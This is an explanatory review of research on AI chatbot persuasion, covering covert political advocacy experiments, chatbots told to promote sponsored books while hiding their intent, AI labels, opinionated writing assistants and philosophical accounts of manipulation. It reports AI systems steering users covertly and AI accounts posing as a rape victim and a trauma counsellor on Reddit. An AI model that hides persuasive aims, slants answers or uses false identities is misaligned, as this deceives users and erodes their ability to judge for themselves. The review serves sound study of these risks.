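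A company might compromise by having its chatbot argue more forcefully only when an opening arises. Velez and colleagues estimated how users would like that. They took 437 opening messages that had led the covert assistant to mention basic income, and generated new replies under the overt instruction. A reward model trained to predict people's preferences scored the covert reply higher in 67 percent of cases. The covert reply's advantage was largest when the overt reply raised basic income, and disappeared when it didn't. These are model predictions, but they suggest that users would find open advocacy annoying when they had asked about something else.

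Even though the assistant's remarks were restrained, people in the covert group were slightly less willing than the control group to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. They sent about as many messages as everyone else, but they were being paid to use it.

### How often people bring up politics

If chatbots persuade mainly when the subject comes up, it matters how often people raise politics themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures from 250,000 conversations with Claude in one week of September. About 5.75 percent of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were about elections or voting. People asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent.

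On the platform built by Velez and colleagues, economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations during the eight weeks, the midterms in 0.74 percent, immigration in 0.3 percent and abortion in 0.04 percent. A company that wanted to shift opinions on abortion by waiting for the topic to come up would therefore have far fewer chances than the experiment had with basic income.

People talk to chatbots about politics much more as a vote approaches. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that election-related activity was just over 1 percent in the weeks before that year's vote, although that figure covers all use of the company's products. The timing matters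 because an effect that fades within weeks can still change a vote if the conversation takes place on the morning of the election.

A small share of conversations can also involve a large share of people. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks. If elections came up at random in 0.51 percent of conversations, about a third of such users would discuss an election at least once. The true share is probably lower, because some people talk about politics often and others never do. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) notes that between 8 and 40 percent of American adults say they have used AI for election information, depending on the survey question.

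The same project, based at Princeton University, checked what answers such people get. In the last days before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users asked their own accounts the same questions with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and with it off. Two AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. With memory on, answers leaned slightly further towards the user's own party, by about 0.1 standard deviations. Such a slant is unlikely to change users' minds, though it might strengthen their existing opinions, as one-sided facts did in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

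### Whether laboratory results overstate the danger

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat that persuasive chatbots pose to democracy, because those experiments guarantee a conversation that rarely happens otherwise. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, had similarly argued almost three months earlier that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. David Rand, a co-author of several of the large persuasion experiments, agrees that getting people to engage is hard, but AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that he still expects chatbots to become increasingly important in political campaigns.

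In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects in the 2026 midterms and found none. One campaign used AI chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied. Even if the chatbots had shifted those who replied by 21 percentage points, as the overt conversation did on basic income, the campaign would have gained fewer than four votes per thousand voters targeted.

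Tadepalli's other election evidence is less convincing. Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. Many things can make polls wrong, and the advertising might have reduced Republican losses. Advertisements are also single messages, so their failure would be weak evidence about conversations.

A campaign might find AI persuasion worth paying for even if most people ignore its chatbot, as long as the remaining conversations are cheap enough. Simon cites an estimate from the study that compared Claude with campaign videos that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $75 with AI and about $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people.

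Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader. But Linch describes an exception, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users for persuasiveness. Some used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The obstacle that Simon describes is absent on this forum, because everyone who posts there has asked for counter-arguments and intends to read them.

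### Small effects and very large audiences

The opposing argument is that even a small effect can matter if an assistant has enough users. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. For an assistant with a billion users, a shift of one percentage point would mean ten million people changing sides.

That figure is very uncertain. The interval around the one-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the same multiplication gives anything from 16 million people moving the wrong way to 37 million moving the right way. A larger audience makes the effect matter more, but it doesn't make the estimate more certain. The researchers also paid people to have ten conversations a week, prompted them to talk about economics, and used an issue on which few people have firm opinions. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues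 and in prominent elections.

A determined company could do more than the researchers did. It could train a model to persuade instead of adding a paragraph to its instructions, or have it draw on biased sources. It could also slant answers on many political subjects at once, which would give it far more chances to influence users. But hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in the chatbot's replies, so outsiders could look for it by asking the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers over time. Slanting more subjects would give them more places to find it.

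### When users ask for advice

The experiment on basic income leaves out people who come to a chatbot because they haven't made up their minds. They have chosen the subject, want an answer and may have no opinion to defend. Undecided voters seem to turn to chatbots most in contests that get little attention. Anthropic found that people voting on a judge or a ballot measure were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* finds that users mostly want information rather than recommendations, but it also mentions press reports of voters photographing their ballots and asking chatbots to help fill them out.

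In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let a randomly chosen group talk with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but it had little effect on their understanding of economics or their uncertainty about inflation. A survey of beliefs alone would therefore have missed most of its influence.

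By contrast, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) found that participants' donations did not differ whether they had first talked with an AI adviser, talked with another person or received no advice. Participants considered the AI more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and it gave them more facts. An AI did raise more money in the British experiment on donations to Save the Children, but its task there was to get people to give.

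People in the two advice experiments may also have differed in how sure they were about what to do. A household worried about prices may not know how to respond and can act on the advice to "spend less", while someone deciding about a donation may already know how generous they want to be. A voter facing a list of unfamiliar judges seems closer to the household, but Anthropic's usage figures can't show whether Claude's answers changed any votes.

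## Whether users notice that they are being persuaded

People who talk to a chatbot nearly always know that it is a chatbot, but they often don't notice when it steers them. Telling them about the steering has weakened its effect in some experiments and made little difference in others. In one set of experiments, people were easier to persuade when they thought they were talking to a machine, because they didn't bother to argue with it.

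### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* gives the most detailed evidence on whether users notice persuasion. In two experiments, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book that they expected to receive. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others told a chatbot what they liked to read. Both showed sponsored books first. The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with similar results.

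After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books it had favoured. The last column of the table shows the share of the books each participant named that were sponsored, averaged across participants, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
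| Chatbot with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no significant difference, so the large effects came from instructing the chatbot to promote sponsored books.

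The chatbots' methods help explain why so few people noticed. They wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and often attached warnings to the unsponsored books. Gushing praise is easier for a shopper to recognise than the fact that a book dismissed in one dull line deserved a paragraph. When the researchers told the chatbots to hide their intent, the promotion became weaker as well as harder to see. The gap in length shrank to 29 words, and the chatbots tailored their descriptions to the shopper less often.

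Only 22.3 percent of people reported any bias when the chatbot promoted sponsored books without a label, and 14.6 percent did when it hid its intent. Those who noticed could usually identify the promoted books. Of the books they named, 80 percent were sponsored in the first group and 68 percent in the second.

These figures don't directly show how many people the chatbot influenced without their noticing, because some would have chosen a sponsored book anyway. The group with the neutral chatbot gives an estimate of how many:

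- **Promotion without a label:** the chatbot swayed about 61.2 − 26.8 = 34.4 percent of participants, and 22.3 percent noticed bias. Even if it had swayed everyone who noticed, at least 12 percent were swayed without noticing.
- **Hidden promotion:** the chatbot swayed about 40.7 − 26.8 = 13.9 percent, and 14.6 percent noticed. From these totals alone, everyone it swayed could have noticed.

The people who noticed are unlikely to be exactly the people who were swayed. If noticing was unrelated to being swayed, about 27 percent of the first group and 12 percent of the second were swayed without noticing.

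### What the label and the debriefing changed

Participants in the labelled group read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each one. They chose sponsored books 5.7 points less often than people who saw no label, but the difference was not significant. The standard errors imply an interval from about 12.5 points less often to 1 point more often, so the label could have removed up to a third of the promotion's effect, or none of it. The researchers also ran the labelled group about three weeks after the unlabelled one, rather than assigning people to the two groups at random. Still, most of the promotion's effect remained with the label.

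Even when labels were shown, detection averaged only 35 percent. The researchers suggest that participants saw the labels but didn't connect them to the way the chatbot argued. However, the question was about bias or promotional steering, and some people may not consider an openly labelled advertisement biased.

Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction, since people kept promoted books as often as other books. But the books cost $7.40 on average, and most people in every group preferred a dollar. Many participants probably didn't care much which book they got, and might examine advice about a laptop or a pension more closely.

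Finally, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three promotion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and hardly changed with the search page. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels, so the explanation must have had an effect on them that the labels did not.

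### Labels that name the author

Several proposed laws would require labels on AI-written text, whether or not anyone paid for it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o wrote in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about its author.

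Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. The AI label changed this increase by 0.11 points compared with no label (interval −1.73 to 1.96), and by −1.04 points compared with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). These intervals rule out a large effect of the AI label, but not a reduction of one or two points. Among older people, support rose about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human label.

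The label described the AI as an expert trained in American policy, which is more flattering than "AI-generated". The researchers had also corrected the factual errors in the messages, so ignoring the label did not expose readers to false claims.

Labels do reduce belief in AI-generated images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labeling an image reduced people's belief in the claim it implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because a photograph is evidence that something happened and a generated picture isn't. The quality of an argument, such as one for paying student athletes, doesn't depend on whether a machine wrote it.

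People chatting with an AI usually know that it is one, even without a label. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 1,500 people discussed a policy with a chatbot. Of those who saw no label, 98 percent said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot.

### Arguing with a machine

Researchers can test whether it matters that users know they are talking to an AI by having the same AI pose as a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments of this kind from a paper by Tomaino and Jung in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model argued against every participant's view, but some participants believed it was another person.

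People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. They disagreed openly less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino's explanation is that the reasons people give to defend an opinion strengthen their own belief in it. For example, someone who answers "but it's easier to get motivated in the morning" has given themselves another reason to exercise in the morning.

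In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people. Many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in its code, so they saw little point in arguing with it. *Negotiating Dissatisfactory Outcomes* (2025) similarly reports that after an AI made a decision customers disliked, they were more likely to turn to a human, whom they expected to be easier to persuade.

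The supposed AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that it could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it. This is better evidence for the explanation than a correlation between arguing and resistance would be, because the researchers changed people's reasons for arguing. The advantage also shrank when participants couldn't reply to the message. That fits the results of Gallegos and colleagues, whose participants couldn't reply either.

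Other researchers have found that people are more open to opposing views when they come from an AI. *Receptive to AI* (2025) reports four studies, with 2,116 participants, in which people thought such messages were less biased and less intended to persuade them when they came from an AI. Stanford University (2025) describes research by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek with the same general finding. People may therefore resist a chatbot less because they think it has no agenda, whether or not that is true.

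Experiments on conspiracy theories don't show the same advantage. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue against 955 people's conspiracy theories or other poorly supported beliefs. It was about equally persuasive whether the researchers introduced it as an AI or as an expert. The two groups' messages also showed no significant difference in their use of words that connect arguments. But the researchers never said outright that the expert was human. Only 45 percent of the people told they were talking to an expert clearly described a human afterwards, and 21 percent suspected an AI.

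*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of what Tomaino reports. Participants discussed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a chatbot. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points among people who thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a student. People considered the supposed human more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves. The researchers found no evidence that they argued back more with it.

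The size of this difference depends on who was counted. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of that group, but nobody comparable from the AI group. Suspicious people may be harder to persuade. Belief fell by about 12.9 points among those who remained. If the 87 had not changed their beliefs, the average drop for the whole group would have been about 8.8 points, not far above the 7.1 points in the AI group. The excluded people had similar initial beliefs, ages and education to the rest, but that doesn't show that they would have responded the same way.

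The topics may explain some of the disagreement. When people discuss the best time to exercise, they rely mostly on their own reasons, so it matters whether they produce any. In a conversation about vaccines, the chatbot presents facts that the user can't check on the spot, and trust in the source may matter more. Ballot and colleagues also suggest that people have become warier of chatbots. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that people are easier to persuade when they know they are talking to an AI.

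Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"* that about three quarters of people who debated GPT-4 online recognised it as an AI, and that those who thought they faced an AI moved further towards its side. That belief may have made them easier to persuade, or an unusually well-argued case may have made them suspect a machine, and surveys of people's guesses can't settle which.

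### Writing assistants with opinions

An AI can influence people just by suggesting how to finish their sentences. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to favour one answer. The assistant changed both the opinions people expressed in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and their answers in a survey afterwards.

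*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, which *Science Advances* published in 2026. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Scientific American reports that participants mostly didn't think the suggestions were biased or notice that their own views had changed.

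The researchers also warned some participants about the bias before they wrote, and told others about it afterwards. Neither reduced the change in attitudes. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci says this surprised the team, because earlier research had found that warnings and debriefings can protect people against misinformation.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why this influence may be hard to notice. People who wrote with an opinionated assistant shifted from searching their memories for ideas to judging and developing the assistant's ideas. For example, someone might type "Social media has made it easier to", accept the assistant's suggestion "stay close to distant family", and go on to describe weekly calls with a cousin abroad. The calls are real, so the paragraph feels like the writer's own opinion, but without the suggestion it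 might have been about bullying.

Tomaino describes almost the reverse, in which people who don't argue with a chatbot fail to produce reasons for their own side. People who accept a writing assistant's suggestions produce reasons for the assistant's side, and some may also have answered the survey to match what they had just written. In that case, part of the measured change is not a real change of opinion.

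### When warnings work

Warnings reduced persuasion in two other experiments. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a notice disclosed that the chatbot intended to persuade people. About a fifth of those who received the notice didn't correctly recall it afterwards, so it might work better if more people took it in. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the warning was that ChatGPT was biased against the user's party.

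The two successful warnings came just before an argument and gave people a specific reason for caution, either that the chatbot wanted to change their minds or that it was on the other political side. Someone using autocomplete has to apply a warning to one short phrase after another while trying to finish a sentence. The book buyers also had a specific warning, but they had come for recommendations and had little to lose by following one. These differences could plausibly explain the mixed results, though no experiment has compared the same warning across all these settings.

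Warnings can also make people distrust good information. In the experiment on political bias, the chatbot argued for the consensus among economists and had been instructed not to deceive anyone or make up evidence. People who resisted it because of the warning were more likely to keep a misconception.

### What people can report about their own minds

Whether people notice persuasion depends partly on what researchers ask them. Users may know that a chatbot is an AI without realising that it favours one side, or realise this without noticing that it has changed their opinion. Ratings of how persuasive a chatbot was measure something different. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, participants gave higher ratings to the chatbots that seem to have persuaded less.

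People also report seeing things they weren't shown. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 29.5 percent of participants who had seen no AI label said they had seen one. Some of the 97.8 percent of the labelled group who reported seeing the label may therefore have been guessing.

People have difficulty reporting changes in their own opinions. Suppose a woman rates a plan for a new tram line at 60 out of 100, discusses it with a chatbot that favours trams, and then rates it at 65. She may have been persuaded, or she may have given a slightly different answer to the same question. If she answers 60 both times, the chatbot may still have influenced her, because she might otherwise have dropped to 55 after thinking about the cost. To know the chatbot's effect on her, she would have to know what she would have thought without the conversation. A control group can't provide that,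 because it gives only the average opinion of people who didn't have the conversation.

A participant who says the chatbot didn't influence them may be right even when it influenced the group. In the book experiment, 61 of every 100 people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot promoted those books without a label, but about 27 would probably have chosen one anyway. Those 27 would be right to deny that the chatbot had led them to a sponsored book, and the other 34 could sincerely but mistakenly deny it too.

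People who know that a chatbot favours one side still don't know how much to discount what it says. If the woman knows that the chatbot favours trams, she can guess that it has left out some objections, but not how many or how serious they are. She may also miss errors in what it says, since people in the British experiments hardly noticed when more of a partner's claims were false. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, people who recognised their assistant's slant changed their opinions about as much as the others did.

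But someone who is warned and still persuaded hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The chatbot may have given the woman a good reason to support the tram line. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were as good on average as the rest, and avoiding them would not have gotten a shopper a better book.

Researchers could test more directly whether people notice a chatbot's influence by asking them to estimate how many points it had moved their opinions. They could then compare the average estimate with the average effect measured against a control group. If the average estimate were one point and the average effect were eight, people would be underestimating the chatbot's influence as a group, although the comparison wouldn't show which individuals were wrong.

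## When persuasion by a chatbot becomes manipulation

A chatbot can change people's opinions without doing anything wrong, for instance by giving them a good reason they hadn't thought of. It can also do so by deliberately deceiving them, which nearly everyone would call manipulation. Much of what chatbots did in the experiments falls between these two, and philosophers disagree about how much of it counts as manipulation. They disagree most about influence that nobody planned, such as the effect of a chatbot's default leaning. A separate worry is that a chatbot could weaken people's ability to think for themselves even if everything it told them were true.

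### Five ways to influence a vote

Suppose a town is about to vote on banning wood-burning stoves, and residents talk to five different chatbots, each of which resembles something from the experiments.

- Open argument: the chatbot announces that it will argue for the ban, then makes thirty claims about smoke and health, all of them true. At their best, chatbots with instructions to supply facts argued like this.
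- Partly false argument: the chatbot argues just as openly, but ten of its thirty claims are false, a problem that the same instructions made worse.
- Covert remarks: a resident asks how to lower a heating bill, and a hidden instruction makes the chatbot add a true sentence about the harm stoves do. The assistant built by Velez and colleagues slipped in remarks about basic income this way.
- Flattery: the chatbot calls a resident's question unusually perceptive. She enjoys the conversation but doesn't change her mind, which is roughly how praise worked in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues.
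- Unintended leaning: nobody has given the chatbot a side, but it says a lot about smoke and little about the cost of other heating. GPT-4o may have leaned like this in the conversations about feminism.

### Rival definitions of manipulation

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and with coercion, which forces them. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026) compares several accounts of what manipulation is.

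One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this describes subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message too brief to notice makes someone buy a drink without thinking. It does not describe any of the five chatbots, because residents read the replies and think about them. It also leaves out guilt trips and most other things people ordinarily call manipulation. Taken more loosely, the definition covers any non-rational influence on someone's thinking, which would include the flattery but also a graphic warning about smoking and a smart outfit at a job interview.

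Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The covert remarks are a clear case, even though they are true. The open argument isn't manipulation on this view, however one-sided it is. The main problem with this definition is that people also call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative, though these are hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone makes the intention plain.

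A third account treats manipulation as trickery. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, argued that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. By this account, even thirty true claims about smoke could be manipulative if they were meant to distract a poor household from the cost of replacing its stove.

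Supporters of the trickery account disagree about who decides what counts as a fault. In Noggle's early version, the manipulator must regard the belief as false or the emotion as unsuitable. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's approach as influencer-focused. Other philosophers ask whether the belief is actually false. The difference matters for chatbots because a company can set a chatbot to argue for a ban without knowing that ten of the chatbot's claims are wrong.

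Manipulation can also be pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug because the doctor would be upset by a refusal. The doctor has neither convinced nor forced the patient. None of the five chatbots puts much pressure on users, but a chatbot that gave sulky replies when a user tried to leave would. Several philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, which covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common.

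El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, adapt these ideas to chatbots. They call an output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour.
2. It works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
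3. It is likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

A rationally persuasive output works by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Neither definition requires the influence to be intended or hidden. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and also shame a client about their body.

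The table applies four of these definitions to the stove example. It leaves out pressure, which none of the five chatbots uses.

| Chatbot | Non-rational influence | Hidden influence | Trickery | El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open argument | No | No | Only if the selection misleads | Only if it exploits a mental shortcut |
| Partly false argument | No | Only if someone is hiding the errors | Yes, if the facts set the standard | Yes, if it makes decisions worse |
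| Covert remarks | No | Yes | Only if they mislead or distract | Only if they mislead or exploit a bias |
| Flattery | Yes | Only if its purpose is hidden | Yes, if the praise is undeserved | Doubtful if it changes nothing |
| Unintended leaning | No | No, because nobody hid it | No, because nobody is trying to persuade | Yes, if it misrepresents the evidence and makes decisions worse |

The definitions differ most on the covert remarks. A resident who discovered the hidden instruction would probably feel manipulated, even after learning that every remark was true, which supports the hidden-influence account. But that account gives little reason to object to a chatbot that openly argues from false claims if nobody knows they are false. Each definition seems to identify a real fault but miss others.

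Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes people don't need to agree on a definition of manipulation. They can identify which feature of an influence prompted the complaint and ask whether it is objectionable. For chatbots, this would mean asking separately about concealment, falsehood and the exploitation of weaknesses, which is more useful than arguing over whether to call the influence manipulation.

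### Influence that nobody intended

Many definitions of manipulation require a manipulator with intentions, and it is unclear whether a chatbot has any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content and keeps whatever makes people more likely to vote for a candidate. It could end up with tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could drop the requirement of intention, keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone, or say that the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense.

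Michael Klenk offers a different solution, defining manipulators as people who don't care whether their method of influence reveals good reasons to the person they are influencing. The reward model in the British experiments fits this definition because it chose whichever reply it predicted would persuade best. Even when that reply contained a sound argument, the model chose it only for its predicted persuasiveness.

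In *Sophistry on steroids?*, which discusses the ethics of persuasive AI, McKenna (2025) avoids the question of whether chatbots have intentions by treating AI as a technology of persuasion, like radio or television, whose operators have the intentions. This approach works for the chatbots instructed to support the stove ban. It doesn't settle how to judge the unintended leaning, because the company that runs that chatbot isn't trying to persuade anyone about stoves.

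Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate others if they want to get their way and are reckless about how they do it. A company that doesn't know its chatbot leans towards the ban doesn't meet this description. If the company discovers the leaning and keeps it because it likes the results, it comes much closer. The same answers could therefore become manipulative because of what the company knows and why it keeps them.

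### What it means to think for oneself

A common view is that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life. Epistemic autonomy is the part that concerns belief. *Introduction*, Matheson and Lougheed's opening chapter to a collection of essays on the subject, compares several definitions. The most demanding comes from Elizabeth Fricker, who describes a supposedly ideal person who takes nobody's word for anything. Fricker doesn't recommend living this way. Someone who did would know very little, because nobody has time to check everything.

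Thomas Scanlon's account of autonomy is more realistic. Autonomous people may rely on the judgement of others if they have independent reasons to think it is likely to be correct and they weigh it against contrary evidence. For example, a resident who knows nothing about air pollution can autonomously accept a chemist's opinion about smoke if she has good grounds for trusting the chemist.

Matheson, in *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, similarly places autonomy between two extremes. The Maverick refuses all help and ends up with many mistaken beliefs. The Codependent defers to other people about nearly everything, including whom to defer to. An autonomous person decides when to work through a question and when to rely on someone else. Matheson argues that people exercise this control through how they inquire, because they can't simply choose what to believe, just as they can choose whether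 to apply for a job but not whether they get it.

By these standards, asking a chatbot about the stove ban doesn't in itself reduce a resident's autonomy. The effect depends on whether the resident has reasons to trust the answer and remains willing to look at evidence against it.

Epistemic autonomy is also different from having true beliefs. Matheson and Lougheed give the example of Sally, a juror whose judge excludes evidence that would probably mislead the jury. This makes Sally more likely to reach the right verdict, but she no longer assesses all the evidence for herself. Someone can also weigh the available evidence carefully and still reach a false conclusion.

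*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with AI reduced participants' false beliefs but built no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones. A chatbot can therefore make people's beliefs more accurate without better preparing them to judge the next false claim.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) warns that this kind of dependence could spread. If AI systems routinely frame people's choices, people's priorities may become less their own, a condition it calls "autocomplete for life". It also argues that people who refuse such help might fall behind those who use it and lose confidence in their own ability to act.

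Some philosophers doubt that autonomy explains what is wrong with manipulation. Sarah Buss points out that manipulated people still make their own choices. Manipulation might also increase autonomy, for example if a teacher manipulates a student into taking a course that improves the student's critical thinking. Defenders of the autonomy explanation can reply that false beliefs make it harder for people to achieve what they have chosen, and that manipulation can reduce autonomy now even if it leads to more later.

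### When a chatbot makes more claims than people can check

Some people worry that a chatbot could undermine epistemic autonomy just by giving too many reasons. The argument has four premises:

1. To form a belief autonomously, people must either assess the reasons for it or have independent grounds for trusting whoever supplied them.
2. A chatbot can make claims faster than its users can check them.
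3. Users lack independent grounds for trusting a chatbot whose task is to win them over.
4. The unchecked claims change users' opinions anyway.

If all four are true, such a chatbot changes opinions in a way that undermines epistemic autonomy, even when every claim is true.

The first premise is close to Scanlon's definition, and it doesn't require people to check everything. The second is hard to deny. In the experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the chatbot made about two checkable claims per message, and the median conversation contained seven such claims. At two minutes each, checking them would take a user about a quarter of an hour, and checking the thirty claims about stoves would take an hour. Having the chatbot explain its reasoning may not help much, because, as *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) acknowledges, evaluating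 complex AI reasoning can itself overburden users.

The third premise is true of some users. A resident who has found a chatbot reliable on many factual questions has a reason to trust it. But that record comes mostly from conversations in which the chatbot wasn't arguing for a position. It may be less accurate when it is, as chatbots were when researchers told them to persuade with facts. People also trust AI without good reason. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who engaged with the reasoning.

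The fourth premise is the least certain, because the experiments don't establish why making more claims is more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* offers three possible reasons. Each claim may persuade people a little more, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong.

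Only the last explanation clearly supports the argument from overload. Suppose a resident reads thirty claims, dismisses twenty-nine, and changes her mind because of one about children with asthma. She has thought about why that claim matters, even though she hasn't checked whether it is true. If she instead changes her mind because thirty claims seem like a lot, she hasn't assessed any of the reasons.

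Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, offer a definition that makes this difference precise. They say that one person rationally persuades another if four conditions hold:

1. The persuader gets the other person to adopt an attitude.
2. The persuader does this only by giving reasons.
3. The other person adopts the attitude because they recognise some of those reasons.
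4. The persuader intends all of this.

Mitchell and Douglas illustrate the third condition with a phone call in which you urge a friend to replace her old phone because it is insecure. She doesn't care about security, but she notices how poor the sound is and decides to buy a new phone. You gave her reasons and she changed her mind, but not because of the reasons you gave. A chatbot that changes people's minds through the sheer number of its claims would fail the same condition, even if all thirty claims were true. The partly false argument also fails the second condition, because Mitchell and Douglas count only facts as reasons.

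They argue that even persuasion that meets all four conditions can be wrong, because it can share the faults that make manipulation wrong, such as interfering with people's ability to decide for themselves, leading them into mistakes, or treating them as less than equals.

One reply to the argument from overload is that people may end up better informed, and *Just the Facts* provides some support for this. Researchers asked 584 people who had become less confident in a conspiracy theory what they had found persuasive. Most cited facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own beliefs, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. But people may not know what changed their minds, and someone who says "it had lots of facts" may have thought carefully about those facts or just been impressed by how many there were.

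The reply also depends on the facts being right. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, GPT-4.5's claims were significantly less accurate than those of the much older GPT-3.5, so more advanced models aren't always more accurate. Even accurate answers may not protect users' autonomy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that when regulators focus on accuracy, developers tend to make answers more fluent and confident, which encourages people to accept them passively.

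Another reply is that barristers and campaigners also present one side, and we don't usually accuse them of manipulation. This is a good objection to the view that selectivity alone is wrong. But a jury hears barristers from both sides, while a resident alone with a chatbot may hear only one.

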